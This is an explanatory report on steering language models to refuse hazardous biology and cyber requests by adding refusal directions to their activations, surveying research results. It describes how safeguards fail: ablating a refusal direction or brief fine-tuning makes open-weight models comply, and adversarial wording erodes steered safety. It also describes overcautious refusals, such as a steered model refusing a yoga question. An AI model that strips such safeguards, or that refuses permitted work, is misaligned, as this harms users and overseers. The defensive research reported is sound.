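# Steering language models to refuse dual-use biology and cyber requests by intervening on internal representations

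## Dual-use requests and the places where a model can be made to refuse

A large language model writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. The companies that build such models want them to answer nearly every question about biology and computer security, and to decline the few whose answers could help somebody start an outbreak or break into a hospital's network. They mostly teach this by showing the model many examples of requests it should decline and adjusting it until it declines similar ones. Researchers have also developed another approach, called steering, which changes the intermediate numbers a model computes while it reads a request and writes its answer. Certain patterns in those numbers go along with refusing. A defender who has found such a pattern can add it to the numbers while the model runs, and the model will then tend to decline.

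It is fairly easy to make a model refuse more often, but much harder to make it refuse hazardous requests while still answering similar harmless ones. In biology and cybersecurity, hazardous and harmless requests are often very similar.

### Two pairs of requests

Two people might ask about the same virus, one to develop a live vaccine and the other to make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that live vaccines require scientists to grow the pathogen they are trying to prevent, so some of the laboratory work and vocabulary overlap. A dangerous request can also look routine. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, described a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research (genetic alteration that gives an organism a new or stronger property) on the chikungunya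 virus. Anthropic's systems blocked the request.

In the cyber pair, one person wants to patch a flaw in a program and another wants to exploit it. Both have to understand the flaw, and a published patch can help an attacker develop an exploit. Anthropic still classifies the two activities differently for its model Claude Fable 5, treating patching as benign and exploit development as "high-risk dual use". It does not classify exploit development as prohibited, because security professionals routinely write exploits to test systems with the owner's permission. Anthropic distinguishes them from criminals by who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

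A dual-use request is one whose answer serves legitimate work but could also help someone cause serious harm. Its topic alone does not settle whether a model should refuse it. A developer can still block requests by topic, but this blocks legitimate work too. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries and, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), passed them to another of its models. Passing a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it is called a fallback. In August Anthropic narrowed the block, and in its own tests biology fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Virology queries remained blocked, so vaccine researchers are still treated the same as people trying to make a virus more dangerous.

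*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) tries to base refusals on finer criteria than topic. One criterion is how much the model's help would contribute to an attack, which can vary within a single topic. Scanning a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing. Scanning it for common security vulnerabilities makes a "minimal" contribution, and writing working exploits as well makes a "meaningful" one. If the model also finds targets and runs the exploits, it has done nearly the whole job. The framework also rates the harm of the action, the expertise it takes, its value to defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. Security experts assigned the ratings, and they sometimes disagreed.

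The framework deliberately leaves out what users say about their intentions. Linder and colleagues show why with two prompts that asked for identical actions under different preambles. Three frontier models refused one and complied with the other. Anthropic's criterion is context, but it doesn't want to take the user's word for that context either, and it checks identity outside the conversation through its *Cyber Verification Program*. Linder and colleagues also suggest wider access for users who have proved who they are.

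A model's internal representations depend on the text it is given, so they can reflect what somebody asks for, and perhaps how suspicious it sounds, but not who is really asking. An operator who wants to treat verified professionals differently has to add that information to the input or switch the intervention on and off by account. A rule applied to one request at a time also cannot reliably catch somebody who spreads a harmful task over many innocent-looking requests, a limit that Linder and colleagues acknowledge in their own framework.

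Many subjects are dual-use, but governments and laboratories single out biology and cybersecurity largely because they expect AI to reduce the skill a person needs to do great damage. In *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the UK Cabinet Office credits AI with helping to find new medical countermeasures, then warns that increasingly capable systems "could lower barriers to harmful activity". Anthropic said in September 2026 that this had already happened in cybersecurity, where elaborate attacks no longer require sophisticated skills and lone individuals can create threats that were out of their reach a year before, as Ortutay reported. Anthropic sees misuse of its models directly, but it described the cases it published as its most notable and novel ones, not as typical.

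### What a model computes while it reads

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers that encodes the token and its position. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "it" can include information about what "it" refers to. A feed-forward block then processes each vector separately.

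Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying and changing the insides of language models, gives the update at layer $l$ in two steps, which in slightly simplified notation are

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Attn}^{l}(x^{l})$$

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^{l}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

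Here $x^{l}$ is the vector entering the layer, and $\text{Attn}^{l}$ and $\text{FFN}^{l}$ are the outputs of the attention block (which also uses the vectors of earlier tokens) and the feed-forward block. Applying the two lines layer by layer shows that the vector at any depth equals the one that entered the first layer plus everything the blocks have added since. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states the same result and, like most accounts, omits a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

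The residual stream is the running vector for each token, which every layer reads from and adds to. Later papers trace this view of the model to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token. One of these tokens becomes the next piece of the answer, and the process repeats.

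Activations are the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token. The model computes them afresh for every request, whereas its weights are numbers set during training that stay the same whatever the user types. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a request of twenty tokens produces about 2.6 million numbers in the residual stream alone, counting one vector per token per layer.

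The additive structure makes steering practical. If a defender adds a fixed vector $v$ to the residual stream at layer 15, $v$ remains in the sum at every later layer unless a later block cancels it. The later blocks also compute their outputs from a stream that includes $v$. One addition in the middle of the stack can therefore change the first word of the answer from "Sure" to "Sorry", and the rest of the answer tends to follow from that word.

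### Where a request can be stopped

By the time the pathogen-enhancement request reaches a chatbot, the developer has already had two chances to stop it. One was to keep the relevant knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance*, training models of 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training set. The resulting models did no better than chance on one of two tests of hazard-related biology, with no visible loss in unrelated subjects.

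The developer could also have changed the weights after the main training, in several ways. Fine-tuned refusal, the standard method, trains the model on examples or preferences about which requests to decline. Unlearning tries to remove the model's ability to supply certain knowledge. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues used as a comparison, trains the model so that its activations on harmful text are at right angles to the original ones, while its activations on harmless text stay the same.

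When the request arrives, a separate classifier may screen it before the main model sees it. If the request passes, the system places it after the operator's standing instructions, which can tell the model what to decline. While the model processes the request, a defender can read its activations, change them, or both. A classifier can also check the answer as the model generates it.

A method counts as representation-level if it reads or changes activations, or trains the model towards a target defined on activations.

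| Where the defender acts | Representation-level? | What the user usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No | A wrong or empty answer |
| Weights | Circuit breaking and some unlearning: yes. Fine-tuned refusal: no | A refusal, or a wrong or garbled answer |
| Prompt | No | A refusal |
| Activations | Yes | A refusal, if the defender steers towards one |
| Separate classifier on input or output | No, unless it reads the main model's activations | A notice, or an answer from another model |

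All training changes activations, because activations depend on weights, so a training method counts as representation-level only if its objective explicitly includes activations. A probe, which is a small classifier that takes the main model's activations as input, is also representation-level, even though it may do the same job as a classifier that reads text.

Steering also differs from the others in requiring the defender to control the machine that runs the model. A company has that control when it keeps its weights private and sells access, but once the weights are public, anybody can run the model without the steering. O'Brien and colleagues call this freedom to modify a downloaded model "the defining challenge" of safety for open-weight models, and it is especially serious for a safeguard outside the weights.

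### Refusal, lost capability and external block

A hazardous request may go without a useful answer for different reasons, which people who write about safeguards often fail to distinguish. In a refusal, the model declines to answer but still has the knowledge. Steering leaves that knowledge in place because it doesn't change the weights, and fine-tuning mostly leaves it in place too. Jain and colleagues concluded in 2023 that fine-tuning typically puts a thin "wrapper" around abilities that survive underneath. Later evidence supports this. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred steps of further fine-tuning, or fewer, can consistently undo the existing defences for open-weight models. A refusal can also be partial, and Linder and colleagues raise the option of an answer that keeps some of the value for an honest user.

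Lost capability means that the model tries to answer but does badly because someone has removed or suppressed what it needs. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are the clearest example. The main tests were factual questions given to models without chat training, so a low score is evidence of missing knowledge but not of unwillingness to answer. The filtering withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazard-related text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) interprets this result and a later one as showing that undoing a filter takes orders of magnitude more computation than undoing a safeguard added after training.

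However, a model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, which matters a good deal for a model that can search the web. Models with circuit breaking did poorly even with the abstract, but fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly removed that protection. No defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied text.

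An external block uses a component outside the model to stop the exchange, leaving the model's willingness and knowledge unchanged. In Fable 5, a separate classifier makes the decision and the user then gets an answer from Claude Opus 5, so this is not strictly a refusal. An outside tester who sees only text may not be able to tell a block from a refusal unless the interface labels it. A tester who counts only harmful answers will give the same perfect score to a model that refused, one that lacked the knowledge, and one that never received the question.

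The Frontier Model Forum, a body of leading AI developers, separates capability limitation, behavioural alignment, and detection and intervention in its issue brief *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), according to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2*. These categories correspond fairly well to lost capability, refusal and external block. The brief also has a category for access control, where the choice between those three outcomes has its largest practical effect. SecureBio (2026), in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, reserves a tier of risky biology for verified researchers. An operator can lift a steered refusal or an external block for such a researcher by changing a setting. Knowledge that the model never acquired is harder to provide, although O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting the model consult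 a restricted database when it is working for somebody the provider trusts.

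## Computing a refusal direction and adding it during generation

An operator needs a vector that produces refusal before they can switch a steered refusal on or off. Finding one takes a few hundred prompts and a subtraction, with no training. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that this works in 13 openly available chat models from five families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They took the subtraction from earlier work on features such as truth and sentiment, and later work on steered refusals mostly starts from their method.

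### From two sets of prompts to a vector

The defender needs two sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, that are otherwise as similar as possible. Arditi and colleagues took harmful instructions from four public collections and harmless ones from Alpaca, a large set of everyday instructions. They used 128 of each to compute candidate vectors and kept 32 of each to choose among them. The defender runs the model on every prompt and records the residual stream at each layer.

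The defender also has to choose which tokens in the prompt to record at. Chat software wraps each request in a template, which puts a few marker tokens between the request and the answer. Arditi and colleagues recorded at these tokens, which are the same for every prompt and come after the whole request, just before the model starts its answer. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) add in *COSMIC* that recording there helps keep the subject of the request out of the vector.

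Write $x_i^{l}(p)$ for the residual stream at layer $l$ and closing token $i$ when the model reads prompt $p$. The difference-in-means vector is the average over the harmful prompts minus the average over the harmless ones:

$$r_i^{l} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{l}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{l}(p)$$

Features that the two sets of prompts share, such as the template and the fact that every prompt is an instruction, tend to cancel, so the vector mostly encodes the differences between the sets, including ones the defender never thought about. If the harmful prompts happened to be longer, the vector would partly encode length.

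Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones, rather than refused prompts with answered ones. The difference is small in a chat model that refuses nearly everything harmful, but the two contrasts can give different directions. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work in which Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the instruction itself and a separate refusal direction at a token after it. Under some adversarial prompts, the model still represented a request as harmful but no longer refused it. A defender who records activations at the wrong token may therefore get a vector that marks harm but does little to make the model refuse.

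In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) computed a refusal direction from prompts sorted by whether the model had refused them. They then measured how closely questions from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, align with that direction. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In Llama-3.1-8B, at the layer where the direction was clearest, benign prompts scored about 0.03 and a reference set of harmful prompts about 0.34. WMDP questions in open-ended form scored only 0.11 to 0.12, even those that the model refused in most of ten attempts. Technical hazards thus seem to align only weakly with a direction built from general harmful prompts.

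When Epifantsev and colleagues gave the model the same questions with four options and an instruction to answer with a letter, the similarity fell below 0.04 and refusals almost disappeared. The activation at the closing tokens depends on both the prompt's subject and the kind of answer it calls for, so a vector computed from one format may not suit another. The pattern was much weaker and noisier in the second model, Qwen3-8B, and Epifantsev and colleagues call that result only suggestive.

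### Choosing one candidate

A model with 32 layers and five closing tokens yields 160 candidate vectors, many of which do little. Arditi and colleagues picked one per model by trying each candidate on the validation prompts. Their measure of refusal was the probability that the answer would open with a token typical of the model's refusals, such as "I". A candidate had to pass three tests:

- Adding it to harmless prompts made a refusal opening, on average, more likely than not.
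- Removing it barely changed the model's next-word predictions on harmless prompts. The limit was a KL divergence of 0.1, KL divergence being a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.
- It came from the first 80% of the layers.

Among the candidates that passed, they kept the one whose removal most reduced refusal of harmful prompts. This is a slightly odd way to choose a vector for defence, since the vector only has to pass the test of inducing refusal and may not be the best at it. Removing a refusal direction generally makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise decline, which is a serious concern for models with public weights.

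The best layer and token vary from model to model, so a defender has to repeat the search for each new one. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used the same method on three newer models and selected layer 15 and the last token for Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 and the fourth token from the end for Llama 3.2 3B, and layer 20 and the eighth token from the end for Qwen 3 8B.

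Siu and colleagues object to identifying refusals by their typical opening tokens. An answer that begins "I can do that!" complies but starts with a refusal token, while a refusal that begins "Here's why I cannot help" does not start with one. The approach also requires the defender to know in advance how a given model phrases its refusals. Their method, COSMIC, evaluates each candidate direction by its effect on the model's activations, without using the output text.

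It works as follows. The defender computes candidates from 180 prompts of each kind, then finds the tenth of the layers where harmful and harmless prompts look least alike. On 100 validation prompts of each kind, the defender records the average activations in those layers under four conditions: harmless prompts as they are ($\bar a$), harmless prompts with the candidate added ($\bar a_{+}$), harmful prompts as they are ($\bar b$), and harmful prompts with the candidate removed ($\bar b_{-}$). The score is

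$$\cos(\bar a_{+}, \bar b) + \cos(\bar a, \bar b_{-})$$

A good candidate direction makes each kind of prompt resemble the other. COSMIC excludes candidates that come from late layers or change ordinary predictions too much, then picks the one with the highest score.

Siu and colleagues found that, on eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, vectors chosen in this way steered about as well as those chosen by checking answers for refusal openings. COSMIC also found usable directions in weakly aligned models and in models that an adversarial set-up had made refuse everything, where the text of the answers can't be used to choose a direction. It could make the weakly aligned models behave more safely with few additional false refusals (refusals of requests that the policy allows).

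However, the score measures resemblance to harmful prompts, so the defender still has to check that the model refuses. COSMIC also needs two sets of labelled prompts that the model represents differently. In Gemma-2-27B, the representations of the two sets looked unusually similar across the model's layers, and Siu and colleagues warn that a good direction may be extremely hard to extract from it.

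### Adding the vector, with a worked example

Once the defender has a vector $r$, steering replaces each activation $h$ at the chosen layer and tokens with

$$h' = h + \lambda r$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Arditi and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$, which shifts an activation by the whole distance between the two averages. They added the vector at the layer it came from and at every token. Others leave most of the prompt alone and start at its last token. Either way, the software repeats the addition for each new token the model generates, so the push towards refusal continues throughout the answer.

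Suppose for illustration that activations had two numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful prompts give (5, 2) and (3, 4), with an average of (4, 3). Two harmless prompts give (2, −2) and (0, 0), with an average of (1, −1). The difference-in-means vector is then

$$r = (4, 3) - (1, -1) = (3, 4)$$

which has length 5. To see how far any activation lies along this direction, multiply its two numbers by 0.6 and 0.8 (that is, by $r$ divided by its length) and add the results. The harmful average scores 4.8 and the harmless average −0.2. Suppose also that the rest of the model refuses whenever the score exceeds the midpoint, 2.3.

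The model receives three new requests. The first is hazardous but innocuously worded. Its activation is (2, 0) and its score is 1.2, so the unsteered model answers it. The second is a legitimate question from a vaccine laboratory, with an activation of (2, 0.5) and a score of 1.6. The third is about yoga, with an activation of (1, −0.5) and a score of 0.2. Adding $\lambda r$ to the activations raises every score by $5\lambda$.

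| $\lambda$ | Hazardous request | Vaccine question | Yoga question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2, answered | 1.6, answered | 0.2, answered |
| 0.1 | 1.7, answered | 2.1, answered | 0.7, answered |
| 0.3 | 2.7, refused | 3.1, refused | 1.7, answered |
| 1 | 6.2, refused | 6.6, refused | 5.2, refused |
| 4 | 21.2, garbled | 21.6, garbled | 20.2, garbled |

A coefficient of 0.1 is too small to change any answer. At 1, the model refuses even a harmless request to discuss yoga. At 4, the activation for the hazardous request moves to (14, 16), about four times as far from the origin as any activation in the example so far. The later layers never received such inputs in training, and a real model tends to produce repetitive or meaningless text when steered this strongly.

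Setting $\lambda$ to 0.3 stops the hazardous request, but the middle column shows that it also stops the vaccine question. The vaccine question started closer to the threshold, so any $\lambda$ large enough to stop the hazardous request stops both. Adding the same vector to every request has the same effect here as lowering the threshold from 2.3 to $2.3 - 5\lambda$. This makes the model more cautious but no better at telling the two requests apart, so later work adds a gate, which is a rule for deciding from the activations whether to steer.

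Arditi and colleagues added each model's refusal direction while it responded to 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, and the models began to refuse instructions they normally answer. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment on their three models, which answered only 0% to 3% of such instructions when steered.

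Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, measured how strongly they had to steer a model before it refused benign prompts. They scaled their vectors to length 1 and tried every whole-number strength up to 8. On Tülu-3-8B, the median prompt from OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal, was first refused at a strength of 1. The median was 3 for XSTest, whose benign prompts also sound unsafe, and 5 for Alpaca. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 2, 4 and 6. So harmless requests that sound dangerous are refused first, like the vaccine question in the example. Biologists and security professionals presumably ask a disproportionate share of these.

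Siu and colleagues also tested a variant, affine concept editing, that prevents overshooting. It replaces the activation's component along $r$ with the average component of the harmless prompts, then adds $\lambda r$. In the example, a $\lambda$ of 1 would bring all three requests to a score of 4.8, the harmful average. This keeps the value within the range that later layers normally receive, but it erases whatever this direction had encoded about the individual request.

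### Which prompts to average

To get the best vector, Bodin and colleagues also proposed computing it from the examples of refusal and compliance on which the developer fine-tuned the model, because those examples shaped its refusals. They proved that, under fairly strong assumptions about how activations are distributed, such a vector gives the shortest step across the boundary between complying and refusing.

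To test the idea, they built seven vectors, each from 128 refused and 128 answered examples in a different safety dataset. Three of the datasets were part of Tülu-3-8B's fine-tuning data. They scored each vector by its "steerability", the share of prompts for which some steering strength could flip the model's response without badly degrading the text, averaged over flips from compliance to refusal and the reverse.

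A dataset's score seems to depend on the quality of the contrast within it, with little or no benefit from the model having trained on it. On Tülu-3-8B, the three datasets from its own training scored between 0.924 and 0.990, and the four outside datasets scored between 0.730 and 0.977. But the seven datasets ranked in nearly the same order on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not known to have trained on any of them, and the average advantage of the three was larger there (0.090, against roughly 0.066 on Tülu). In the CoCoNot dataset, the rows that Tülu had trained on did no better than the rows left out of its training (0.924 against 0.928).

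Most developers don't publish their fine-tuning data, so Bodin and colleagues tried to guess it with membership inference, which estimates whether a model trained on a given example. They pooled the seven datasets and built vectors from the 128 highest-ranked examples of each kind. On Tülu, the gain over random picks was at most 0.014, and its reported 95% interval includes zero. On Llama, the selected examples did worse than random ones, in one case by 0.454. With that vector, 41% of prompts degenerated at some dose. The vector from the whole pool did well on both models, with steerability scores of 0.973 and 0.950 and only 2% to 3% of prompts degenerating. A defender without access to the training data therefore loses little by averaging over a large and varied pool.

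These scores don't measure precision. Steerability counts the refusal of a benign prompt as a success, and it allows a different steering strength for each prompt, whereas an operator who steers constantly must choose one. The experiments also covered only a single layer and two models, both built on the same base model.

### How the added vector changes the answer

A vector added at layer 15 can affect the output only through the layers above it. Each attention block in those layers has several heads. A head's attention scores determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and its values determine what it copies from them. The vector could change the attention scores, the values, or what the feed-forward blocks compute.

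Cheng and colleagues separated these routes by steering a model while blocking the vector's influence on one route at a time. To block its influence on the attention scores, they ran the model without steering at each new token, saved the scores, and used them in the steered run. If the vector worked mainly by redirecting attention, the model should have started answering again. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each model answered while steered to refuse.

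| Influence blocked | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| On attention scores | 3% | 14% | 7% |
| On attention values | 57% | 99% | 49% |
| On attention values, direct effect only | 35% | 89% | 19% |
| On feed-forward blocks, direct effect only | 29% | 53% | 62% |

Averaged over the three models and over both inducing and suppressing refusal, freezing the attention scores, so that the model attends to the same tokens as it would without steering, reduced the steering effect by only 8.83%, while freezing the value vectors reduced it by 64%. The feed-forward blocks also matter, especially in Qwen, though Cheng and colleagues did not examine them closely.

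The added vector's direct effect on the values is the same for every request, apart from a rescaling, because each head multiplies whatever it copies by a fixed matrix. Cheng and colleagues converted the resulting output vectors into the words they make more likely. One head in Gemma 2 2B yielded words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding", and another yielded "never". Much of what the vector contributes is therefore a push towards the language of refusal that depends little on the content of the request, which helps to explain why a steered model refuses to talk about yoga.

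The effect is also fairly concentrated. About a tenth of the connections between components, from the steering layer upwards, were enough to reproduce 85% of it. Cheng and colleagues also compared the difference-in-means vector with two trained vectors. The vectors were not very similar (cosines between 0.10 and 0.42), but the connections responsible for their effects overlapped by about 90% or more. The researchers could also set 85% to 96% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect. They hope such findings will lead to more targeted interventions that damage the text less. For now the results cover one behaviour in models of up to 8 billion parameters, steered at one layer each.

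### Side effects of steering every request

An operator may steer a model for reasons unrelated to safety, for instance to make it less sycophantic. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects refusals. They computed vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and hallucination from pairs of multiple-choice answers, and added them to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, using 100 harmful requests both in plain form and with two simple kinds of adversarial wording.

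Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. On plainly worded requests, the change was typically below 15 points. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made models easier to misuse, which is intuitive. But steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made them harder to misuse, which is hard to predict from the trait's name.

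Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to the overlap between each trait vector and the model's refusal direction, which they computed with Arditi and colleagues' method. Vectors that point partly towards refusal make attacks less likely to succeed, and those that point partly away make them more likely to succeed. For the adversarial wording with the clearest effect, the correlation between this overlap and the change in attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. The smallest model showed no such relationship.

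To check whether the overlap was the cause, Li and colleagues subtracted it from each trait vector before steering. If it were the only cause, the change in attack success should have disappeared, but in the five larger models it shrank by only about 15% to 25% on average. The overlap therefore predicts the side effect very well but accounts for a fairly small part of it. Li and colleagues suggest that later layers may rebuild the removed component, or that refusal occupies more than one dimension. Other work points towards the second explanation. For example, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal.

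The protective vectors could also increase false refusals. Li and colleagues compared two vectors on benign prompts in the Qwen models, and the one that pointed towards refusal caused sharply more false refusals as its strength grew. A deliberately added refusal vector points entirely towards refusal, so an operator should expect an even larger increase.

One possible fix is to steer in the other direction on harmless requests that the model wrongly declines. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five steering methods for this on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. With difference-in-means, they included refusals of harmful requests among the examples to steer towards, so that the vector would preserve those refusals. The models then answered 8 to 32 percentage points more of the benign prompts that only sound harmful. Scores on a general knowledge test changed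 by −7 to +1 points, and the share of safe responses to plainly worded harmful requests changed by −8 to +4 points.

When harmful requests were worded adversarially, however, the share of safe responses fell by 15 to 28 points. All five methods, including one designed to preserve justified refusals, reduced safety this way on all four models. An operator who adjusts a steering vector until the false refusals stop, then tests it only on plainly worded harmful requests, would miss most of the loss in safety.

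## Whether biology and cyber refusals have directions of their own

An operator who wants extra refusals only in biology and cybersecurity could compute one vector from hazardous biology prompts and another from hazardous cyber prompts, hoping that each makes the model refuse hazardous requests in its own domain without affecting other requests. If this doesn't work, the operator needs something other than the vector to identify which requests to refuse.

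A biology vector may change more than biology refusals, because without a gate it is also applied to cyber requests and requests for recipes. It leaves those requests unaffected only if the model's later layers react to it differently when the subject is biology. The closest evidence comes from studies that computed separate directions for different kinds of refusal or harm.

### Eleven directions with much the same effect

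*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* makes the broadest comparison, computing a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three chat models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six categories concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests that a language model cannot fulfil, two cover requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer, and one comes from XSTest. Neither biology nor cybersecurity has its own category, although the crime category includes requests for malware.

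In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the refusal directions for two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, though one pair had a similarity of −0.06. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same category had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. The six safety categories were closer to one another, with cosines between 0.51 and 0.92. Biology and cyber refusals are both safety refusals, so their directions may well be similar.

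The researchers then steered the models along each direction and tested them on 200 prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. At the main steering strengths they report, the six safety directions made the models refuse 93% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 97% to 100% of the benign ones. Even the direction computed from incomplete requests made Gemma refuse 92% of the harmful prompts. The researchers conclude that all these directions act as a single control over refusal.

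This result isn't decisive, because at those strengths the models refuse nearly everything, and any two vectors that cause total refusal will look alike. At a lower strength in Gemma, all six safety directions produced refusals of 97% to 99% of harmful prompts, but false refusals ranged from 56% to 82%, so the choice of prompts may affect precision somewhat. These lower-strength figures are hard to trust, however, because the weakest steering reportedly left false refusals at 20% to 29%, far below the unsteered model's 50%. Every direction was also tested on the same mixed set of prompts, so the results don't show whether, for example, the crime direction works best on crimes.

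The directions differed more clearly in the reasons the models gave for refusing. When steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma always cited its own limitations, even for harmful requests. When steered along the direction for incomplete requests, it mostly said it did not understand. The pattern was weaker in the other two models. Llama cited safety more often than any other reason when steered along the first direction.

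Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, isolated this effect by steering Gemma-2-9B-IT on prompts it already declined to answer fully. The directions for harmful requests and for requests to reveal the model's hidden instructions had a cosine similarity of only 0.25. Adding the harmful-request vector to requests for hidden instructions raised the rate of words and phrases typical of safety refusals from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, while random vectors of the same size gave 1.1 to 2.2. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but now on the grounds that the information could harm people. Adding the hidden-instructions vector to harmful requests had a much smaller effect.

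Khindkar and Povarova used only ten prompts per category to compute the directions and ten to test the change in wording. Their word list also includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase comes from more formulaic refusals. Still, the experiment shows that a vector can change the reason a model gives for refusing while mostly not changing whether it refuses.

### Whether one dimension is enough

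The dispute over whether refusal has one direction or many is partly about what "one" means. Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction can control refusal, which doesn't rule out other directions that also control it. According to Khindkar and Povarova, Wollschläger and colleagues found multiple independent directions of this kind in 2025.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions a defender needs. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls a behaviour. With $k$ directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$, each with its own strength, steering becomes

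$$h' = h + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_k v_k$$

If a behaviour has dimensionality $k$, control should improve as the defender adds directions up to $k$, then level off. Wang and colleagues required this pattern both for inducing refusal and for suppressing it. They extracted directions from 200 prompt pairs using three statistical methods, and tried one, two, three and five directions on models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

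One direction was enough for safety refusals, and adding more helped little. All three methods found a usable direction in the smaller model, and two of them did in the larger one, though the directions differed. These results fit both sides of the dispute, since a defender needs only one direction but has several to choose from.

Wang and colleagues got a different result when they told the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Even five directions did not reliably control this behaviour. Removing them barely reduced refusals in the larger model and damaged the smaller model's text. An operator who writes "decline all virology questions" into the standing instructions may be relying on this more complicated kind of refusal.

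However, Wang and colleagues computed the safety directions from activations at the end of prompts and the other directions from activations at the end of complete answers, so some of the difference may come from where they measured. The failures they emphasise also concern suppressing refusals, while a defender wants to induce them. For inducing safety refusals, their results support the simple picture.

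Refusals made for different reasons also have much in common. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals from ignorance with refusals on safety grounds in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on 20 topics, including cybersecurity abuse. One prompt in a set might ask for a fictional person's phone number, which the model can't know, and another for a real person's private number. The other two are close variants that the model should answer. All four prompts share a topic and format, so subtracting the model's representation of an answered prompt from that of its refused counterpart mostly removes the effects of topic and format.

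In six models, the direction for refusing out of ignorance and the direction for refusing on safety grounds had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Because those two grounds for refusal are so different, the directions for refusing hazardous biology and hazardous cyber requests are presumably at least as similar once the effect of topic is removed.

However, classifiers transferred better from the safety pairs to the ignorance pairs than the reverse. A classifier trained to separate refused from answered prompts in the safety pairs was right on 81% to 86% of the ignorance pairs, while one trained on the ignorance pairs was right on only 58% to 63% of the safety pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A high cosine similarity between a biology direction and a cyber direction would therefore not guarantee that a classifier built for one domain works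 in the other.

Son and colleagues also traced where in the network the two kinds of refusal diverge. The component specific to ignorance stayed near zero through most of the network and grew sharply in the final layers. When they converted the final-layer directions into words, the shared direction favoured "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two directions separated words such as "illegal" and "privacy" from words such as "presently". They describe this pattern as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model commits to refusing before it determines the reason.

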